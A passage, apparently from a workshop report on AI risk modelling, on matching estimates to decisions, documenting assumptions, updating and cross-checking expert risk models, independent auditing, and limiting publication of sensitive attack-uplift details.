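One condition is that the estimate should suit the decision. A risk model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of, so its total may be too low. It can still be used to choose between two safeguards, as long as the missing scenarios wouldn't change which one ranks higher. Showing that a model is safe enough to release requires a cautious upper estimate, which such a total doesn't provide. For example, a panel's estimate of the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack doesn't show that the total damage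 is below a legal limit, because other kinds could add to it.

Organisers should also record the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for them and how confident the experts are. The malware estimate, for example, depends on assumptions about criminals' skill and the company's defences. When something changes, an evaluator can use this record to see which estimates are out of date. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule was not enough. A new kind of attack, a surprising test result or the release of a much more capable model would be a good reason to ask the panel again.

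Researchers can sometimes test part of an estimate even if nobody can test all of it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift trials before adding those results to the model. Once analysts have used a trial to adjust an estimate, they can no longer use that trial to test it. Forecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices before they came out, and a malware panel could do the same for a trial with novice hackers.

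The workshop also favoured using several risk models with different structures. If the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, a company may be able to choose it even though the models' estimates of the damage differ. This agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the models are, because two models that use the same panel and benchmark can easily share a mistake.

Participants thought that the organisation checking an estimate should be independent of the developer, and that a firm should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some suggested that developers produce the first risk model and outside evaluators then challenge it using their own information. This would address a weakness of the staff surveys used in some release decisions, which is that the company judges its own model.

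Estimates about dangerous capabilities are harder to publish in full than forecasts like AI 2027, because a detailed account of which steps in an attack benefit most from AI could help attackers. The workshop therefore supported publishing the general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Those bodies would need the individual estimates, the reasons for them and the code that combines them, since no one else could find the kind of errors that outside readers found in the AI 2027 forecast.
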